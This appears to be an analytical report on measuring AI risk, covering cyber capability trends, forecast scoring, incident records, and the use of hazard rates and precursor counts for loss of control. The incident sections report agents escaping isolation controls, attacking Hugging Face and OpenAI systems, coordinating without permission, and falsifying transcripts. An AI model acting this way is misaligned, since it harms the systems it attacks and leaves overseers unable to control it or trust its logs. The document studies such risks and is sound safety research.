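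AISI's trend estimates have gone out of date almost as quickly as the benchmarks. AISI measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether these two results are part of a new, faster trend. The results are also affected by a limit on how much text the models could process, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives as 2.5 million tokens (word fragments).

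Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, independently reached a similar estimate. It worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so the two studies measure slightly different things. Over a year, task length grows about 2.8-fold if it doubles every 8 months, 4.3-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

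None of these figures is a growth rate for k. After a year at AISI's February pace, a curve would be too low by a factor of about six if k doubled whenever task length doubled, but by a factor of only 1.3 if k rose by 10% each time. The smaller error would matter little compared with the other uncertainties. How soon a curve goes out of date therefore depends mostly on the link between capability and successful attacks, which nobody has measured. Until someone does, it seems sensible to review the weights after every major model release instead of once a year.

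### Scoring forecasts

The most direct test is to publish forecasts of moderate losses before the year starts and score them afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The three views in the illustration put the chance of at least one loss above $100 million in a year at 6%, 17% and 99%.

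| View of AI (illustration) | Score if there is no such loss | Score if there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No net effect | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| Moderate | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Severe | 0.99 | 0.00004 |

One year's score depends mostly on luck for the first two views, so forecasters would need to make many forecasts across different sectors, countries and loss sizes. Even these forecasts wouldn't be independent if one AI model or software flaw affected all the outcomes.

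CyberCube has published probabilities that insurers could check against actual claims. It gives a 25% chance that claims in a year will exceed an insurer's plan by 10 percentage points of premiums. If that is right, a ten-year period should contain two or three such years, with only a 2% chance of six or more. A 30-point overshoot is much rarer, so its probability would take far longer to test. CyberCube's post doesn't include a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

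A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition is never met. GovAI's survey gave two probabilities for a $10 billion worm in 2026, one assuming no AI progress and the other assuming a capability for elite exploits. AI did progress, so the first can never be scored, and the second can be scored only if that capability arrived in time. An unconditional forecast for 2026, alongside these two, would have been easy to score in January 2027.

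### Checking the experts

Analysts can test experts much sooner by asking questions whose answers are already known. About nine in ten of a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should contain the true value. Ten questions are enough to expose serious overconfidence. A well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing on three or more of them, while someone whose "90%" ranges contain the true value only half the time has a 95% chance.

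*Scalable Delphi* reports a version of this test on simulated experts. Its calibration experiments used known Cybench and BountyBench results, leaving out one at a time for language models to estimate. This is a fair test of whether a language model can predict a benchmark score, but a weaker guide to whether it can predict quantities such as the number of ransomware groups. SaferAI's simulated experts differed most from its human experts on quantities of that kind, and SaferAI calls for more tests on questions with known answers.

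### Comparing independent models

Insurers compare catastrophe models, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent comparison for AI uplift, in which separate teams estimate the same curve. The teams would need to use the same definition of an event, period and level of AI capability, or they would disagree because they had answered different questions. They should also work without seeing each other's results. SaferAI asked experts to review finished baseline models and worries that this drew the experts' answers towards its own.

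Close agreement between teams would be only modest evidence that their curves are accurate, because the teams would probably rely on the same few attacks and benchmarks. A large disagreement would be more informative. If two teams agreed on the event rate but differed tenfold on the frequency of losses of at least $1 billion, they would know to compare their estimates of the tail of the loss distribution.

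### Recording when attackers use AI

Better incident records could eventually measure k directly. Suppose investigators could establish what share, a, of successful attacks would not have succeeded without AI. If AI has prevented no other attacks, then

k = 1/(1 − a).

If a third of the attacks needed AI, k is 1.5, and if two thirds did, k is 3. The share that needed AI can be much smaller than the share that used it. If attackers used AI in 80% of cases but needed it in only 20%, k is 1.25, and putting 80% into the formula would wrongly give 5.

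Attacks in the illustration are too rare for investigators to estimate k quickly. If six attacks happen in a year and four needed AI, the best estimate of k is 3, but the 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 16. To narrow the interval, investigators would have to pool several years of data, during which k would probably change, or include smaller attacks. They would also need to record failed attempts where they can, since AI may raise the number of attempts without raising the chance that each one succeeds.

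So far, most of the detailed evidence comes from single cases, and often from organisations that can read the AI system's logs. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents under test taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. AI was certainly involved, but no human attacker had chosen the targets, so the case would not fit well on a form whose only question is "did the attacker use AI?"

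A victim usually has much less evidence. They may learn from network logs what an intruder did, but not whether a person or a model chose each step. If attackers move to downloaded models, which leave no records with a provider, the recorded share of attacks that needed AI could fall while the true share rises.

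## Does a frequency make sense for loss of control?

Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system and cannot readily recover that ability. It may happen once or never, unlike a billion-dollar power failure, which is rare but could clearly happen twice. An expected number of loss-of-control events per year might therefore not describe anything real, and it can badly mislead anyone who uses it for periods longer than a year.

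Whether a frequency makes sense depends partly on how loss of control is defined. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found that some researchers use the term only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. A California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to assess the risk, but neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Temporary departures recur, so people can count them per year, as they do burglaries. A frequency is harder to apply to outcomes that nobody can undo.

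### Rare events and unrepeatable ones

Four things make a frequency hard to define or estimate for a permanent loss of control:

- There is no obvious class of similar trials in which to count it.
- It has never happened.
- Each new AI system changes the conditions.
- The first occurrence may end the count.

The lack of past cases is the least serious of these, because a frequency can describe something extremely rare. Murray and colleagues calculate that the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is equivalent to one in 114,155 aircraft years. No single aircraft flies for that long, but a fleet of 10,000 similar aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would reach a billion hours in 33 years, and engineers can test the parts separately in the meantime.

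For loss of control, it isn't clear what to count as a trial. Suppose four years have passed without a loss of control, during which developers released 100 major models and users started a billion runs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. A rule from Laplace assumes that, before any evidence, every chance of failure per trial from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After n safe trials, it gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) for at least one failure in the next m.

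| What counts as a trial (illustration) | Safe trials so far | Trials next year | Chance of a loss of control next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 4 | 1 | 17% |
| A major model | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| An agent run | 1 billion | 2 billion | 67% |

The same clean record gives three very different answers depending on the unit, and nothing in the record shows which unit is right. These answers are not estimates, and few people would start from Laplace's assumption. The calculation also treats past and future trials as alike, but a hundred safe releases of weaker models provide little evidence about a model that can do things none of them could.

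### Two meanings of "1% next year"

Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance that people will lose control of an AI system next year. The expert may think the hazard is constant, so that each year carries the same independent risk. At a rate of 0.01 per year, the chance of a loss of control within fifty years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39%.

Or the expert may be thinking of one particular system about to go into use. The expert gives it a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, which would show at once, and expects no danger from anything later. The chance over fifty years is then still 1%.

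Experts could also mean many other things. The table adds two of them.

| What the expert has in mind (illustration) | Next year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | In year 11, after ten safe years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant, independent hazard | 1% | 9.5% | 39% | 1% |
| One system with a possible fatal flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| A 10% chance that control methods are unsound, which would mean a 10% chance of failure each year | 1% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
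| A hazard that grows by 10% a year | 1% | 15% | Almost 100% | 2.6% |

A single annual figure can't distinguish these views, although they call for different precautions. If the whole danger lies in one system, it makes sense to spend heavily on checking that system before anyone uses it, whereas a constant hazard requires safeguards that keep working for decades. A safe decade would reassure someone who suspects that control methods are unsound, but not someone who expects the hazard to grow with each generation of AI.

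Anyone who asks experts for an annual probability should therefore also ask for the probability over ten years and over fifty years, and for what the annual probability would be after ten years without a loss of control.

### Hazard and survival

Statisticians who study events that can happen only once, such as death, use two quantities that avoid counting repeated events. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that it happens just after t, given that it hasn't happened yet. Dividing time into short slices, as for the Poisson formula, gives

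S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

With a constant hazard, the probability that the event hasn't happened yet is the same as the Poisson probability of no events. The two models differ after the first event. At an exceedance frequency of 0.05 per year, an analyst would expect 2.5 events in fifty years, which is impossible if the first one is permanent. With a hazard of 0.05 per year, there is a 92% chance that the event happens within fifty years.

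Loss of control can still vary in severity. An analyst can keep the ordinary curve, F(x), for losses of control that people recover from. For permanent losses, the analyst can instead draw a survival curve, with time on the horizontal axis. A weighted family of these curves can show disagreement about the hazard.

Survival curves correct the arithmetic but provide no evidence about how large the hazard is. An actuary can measure the hazard of death at age 70 because millions of people have reached that age. AI development has only one history, which can contain at most one permanent loss of control.

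### Are the imagined repetitions real?

Kaplan and Garrick allow a frequency to come from imagined repetitions, such as operating one power plant for millions of years to see how often a fault occurs. Similarly, an analyst could imagine releasing the same AI system thousands of times and counting how often people lose control of it.

The frequency depends on what stays the same in each repetition. If every repetition uses an identical copy of the system, and the flaw always shows, the frequency is either 0% or 100%. The expert's 1% then reflects only ignorance, like uncertainty about the die under the cover. If the developer instead retrains the system each time with different random choices, perhaps 1% of the resulting systems have the flaw, and the frequency is 1%. Both thought experiments are reasonable, so the same 1% can represent either ignorance or chance.

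People who reject such thought experiments can still give a direct probability for a single event, and Kaplan and Garrick argued that someone who lacks data has no alternative. But their worked example was about turbine shutdowns at one plant, and they could draw on the records of similar turbines at other plants. There are no closely equivalent records for loss of control.

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, makes a more basic objection. He accepts a frequency only if the analyst can describe a population of similar cases. He would not define a frequency for a terrorist attack, for example, but he would allow a subjective probability. If a frequency can't be defined, it has no true value to be uncertain about, and a family of curves expressing that uncertainty is meaningless.

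Aven defines risk without mentioning probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from his work with Ortwin Renn, in which risk is uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for something that people value. A probability is one way to describe that uncertainty, but it depends on background knowledge that may be poor. Aven gives the example of an analyst in the 1970s who assigns a 1% probability to offshore oil divers developing health problems over the next thirty years. Many divers later became seriously ill. The 1% might have been a fair summary of what people knew at the time, but it didn't show how little they knew.

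As a remedy, Wilson and colleagues recommend rating the knowledge behind each probability as strong, moderate or weak, an idea that also comes partly from Aven. The ratings would distinguish a 1% failure rate for a well-tested aircraft part from a 1% chance of losing control of an AI system. Even a careful assessment may get a weak rating if there is little data.

Aven seems right that a permanent loss of control has no frequency that can be measured, but an analyst can still build a family of curves for it. "Present control methods don't work on systems this capable" is a claim about the world that is either true or false. An expert can give it a 10% probability, then give one survival curve in case it is true and another in case it is false. This requires only conditional probabilities, not imagined repetitions. The analyst does have to give up the idea that each curve shows a frequency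 that someone could in principle count.

### Probabilities, intervals and bands

A direct subjective probability is the simplest substitute for a frequency, and someone who has to make a decision next week may need one, but it is very hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of permanent loss of control next year and another gives 5%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0025, so the lower forecast scores better. If loss of control would also stop anyone from keeping score, the lower forecast scores better whenever anyone can compare them, and a forecast of zero scores best. Scores are informative only for milder outcomes, after which people can still compare forecasts.

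Giving an interval is more modest than giving a single probability. Wilson and colleagues explain that a probability between 25% and 50% means at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as getting heads in one. An expert might put the probability of loss of control next year between 0.1% and 10%. That is enough to justify a safeguard that is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%, but not enough to decide on one that is worthwhile only above 1%.

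Intervals also widen quickly if nobody specifies how the risk in one year relates to the risk in the next. An annual chance of 0.1% to 10% becomes a fifty-year chance of 5% to 99.5% if the hazard is constant, but stays at 0.1% to 10% if the risk comes from a single possible flaw. An expert who isn't sure which applies can say only that the fifty-year chance is between 0.1% and 99.5%.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use bands in a full framework for assessing AI systems. They adapted it from probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how often chains of failures lead to an accident. An assessor

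1. lists the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and what it can access, and looks for hazards in each;
2. traces the pathways from these hazards to harm in society, working both forwards and backwards;
3. places each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity;
4. records the evidence and assumptions, and combines the results in a report card.

According to Murray and colleagues, the suggested formula for likelihood multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. If the bands for these are 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%, their product lies between 0.001% and 1%, a thousandfold range, although each band spans only a factor of ten. "Misuse" also describes an attacker better than an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes.

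Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods fit AI poorly. A system that can discover and exploit new ways to fail has a failure probability that changes over time, so the average time between past failures is not enough to predict future ones. They argue that broad bands still allow reasoned analysis where precise probabilities would not. That is fair, and later assessors can check the recorded assumptions. But a wide band can still miss the truth, and a report card that combines many risks could make a guess about loss of control look as well supported as an estimate for phishing. A strength-of-knowledge rating beside each band would help readers see the difference.

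### Why SaferAI changed its approach

SaferAI originally meant its quantitative method to cover loss of control. Murray and colleagues listed it among the intended applications, and SaferAI planned to address it after modelling cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear risks. SaferAI has since said that it is pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach.

Murray and colleagues noted that loss of control has no baseline, because nobody can lose control of an AI system in a world without AI. Calculating the frequency multiplier, k, would therefore require dividing by zero. An analyst could still compare one AI system with another, but would first have to estimate the absolute risk of at least one of them.

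Carlucci and colleagues, one of whom works at SaferAI, conclude that the method fails at every stage when applied to loss of control. Loss of control has no catastrophic precedents and no established equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, which divides cyberattacks into steps that experts can estimate. Tests of whether a system *would* act against its operators, rather than whether it could, are too immature to use as inputs. The lack of steps is probably the hardest of these problems to work around, because the method depends on asking experts narrow questions.

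They instead tried three methods from safety engineering on an imaginary AI company whose own staff use a coding agent. They count it as loss of control if people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The first method is to look for gaps in the company's published plans, the second is to work out how each control could be unsafe, and the third is to examine how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to create a danger.

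The search for gaps alone produced about 50 findings. For example, the published material that Carlucci and colleagues used names someone who can expand the use of an AI system early, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. They also questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast an agent can act. A company can fix problems like these without knowing the hazard rate.

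These methods also avoid a weakness of fault trees, which trace an accident back to broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that a system containing AI can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended. But a list of hazards doesn't show which gap matters most or how much to spend on it. Carlucci and colleagues add that other analysts would plausibly have found different hazards.

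*Dark Speculation* (2025) combines detailed scenarios with a frequency-severity model, which assumes that the process producing the events doesn't change over time. The scenarios may help experts imagine the size of the loss, but the model's assumption is still wrong if the hazard changes.

### Counting the near misses

A partial way out is to count precursors, which are less serious events that could have led to a loss of control if more safeguards had failed. These do repeat. If r(t) is the rate of precursors and q(t) is the probability that one of them escalates, then

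h(t) = r(t) × q(t),

as long as every loss of control starts with a precursor of the kind being counted. With ten precursors a year and a one-in-10,000 chance that each escalates, the hazard is 0.001 per year.

Many incidents in 2026 were candidates for loss of control. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cyber evaluations, then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and no human directed the attack. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but it was not a loss of control in the sense used here, because OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs once it noticed and later quarantined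 the model mainly responsible.

It is unclear how many precursors this was. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. An analyst could count one precursor or 700, but the 700 agents were far from independent because they coordinated on a shared message board. OpenAI's timeline also includes unintended internet access in May and administrator access to an internal service in June, which could count as separate precursors.

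The rate in these tests may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Agents doing ordinary work probably meet fewer impossible tasks. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. So r depends on the task and the stage of training, even for a single model.

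People also have to notice a precursor before they can count it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw some message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant it was. Counts based on logs may also be unreliable, since METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

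Better records could solve much of this. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that many incident databases consist of voluntary reports, which may favour cases that attract publicity over the most likely or most severe ones. With a common definition and compulsory reporting, a few years of data could give a fairly good estimate of r.

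Analysts could learn very little about q, the probability that a serious precursor escalates, from records of precursors that did not escalate. Suppose they have 30 such records. If the precursors are independent and equally dangerous, q could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). To show with the same confidence that q is below one in 1,000, the analysts would need about 3,000 precursors without an escalation, which would take about 300 years at ten a year.

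By then the AI systems would be very different. Escalation probably depends on capability, because a more capable system could do more with the same access. Suppose better isolation cuts precursors from ten a year to five, while newer systems raise the chance that each one escalates from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The hazard rises fivefold, from 0.001 to 0.005 per year, but someone tracking only the number of precursors might conclude that the risk had halved.

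### How nuclear engineers estimate escalation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed accident precursors since 1979, when it began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Lewis committee urged it to make more use of operating experience. When something goes wrong at a plant, analysts mark the failed equipment as failed in a model of that plant, then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. An event counts as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million.

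Analysts can estimate the frequency of core damage without waiting for a meltdown. Suppose a pump fails and two independent backups remain, with failure probabilities of 2% and 5%. The conditional chance of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. If 100 reactors together have two events in a year, this one and another with a conditional chance of 0.0004, the estimated frequency of core damage is (0.001 + 0.0004)/100 per reactor-year, or about once in 70,000 reactor-years.

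The calculation works because engineers can estimate q from its parts. They test pumps and valves many times and know which safeguards remain, and real accidents provide a rough check. But the same fault can have very different results. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while the plant was running at low power, and the operators regained control. In 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which was running near full power, and part of the core melted.

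AI developers have no comparable model of the safeguards that would keep an incident from becoming a permanent loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the evidence on how well controls work as severely limited. The safeguards may also fail together because a capable AI system, unlike a mechanical fault, can search for a way around all of them. If a system that defeats one safeguard has a 50% chance of defeating the next, multiplying failure rates from separate tests could make q far too low.

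Simulated incidents can fill part of the gap. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI models on precursor behaviours and compares the scores with the models' failure rates in contained scenarios. The test used 13 models and five scenarios in each of four areas of risk, which gives 65 comparisons per area. A good correlation would show that the score helps to rank models and situations by danger, but it would not turn a score into a probability. The 65 comparisons also provide less evidence than 65 separate models would, because they reuse the same 13 models. The main limitation is that every scenario is contained, so the simulations can show how often a system breaks its rules but not how often people would then fail to stop it.
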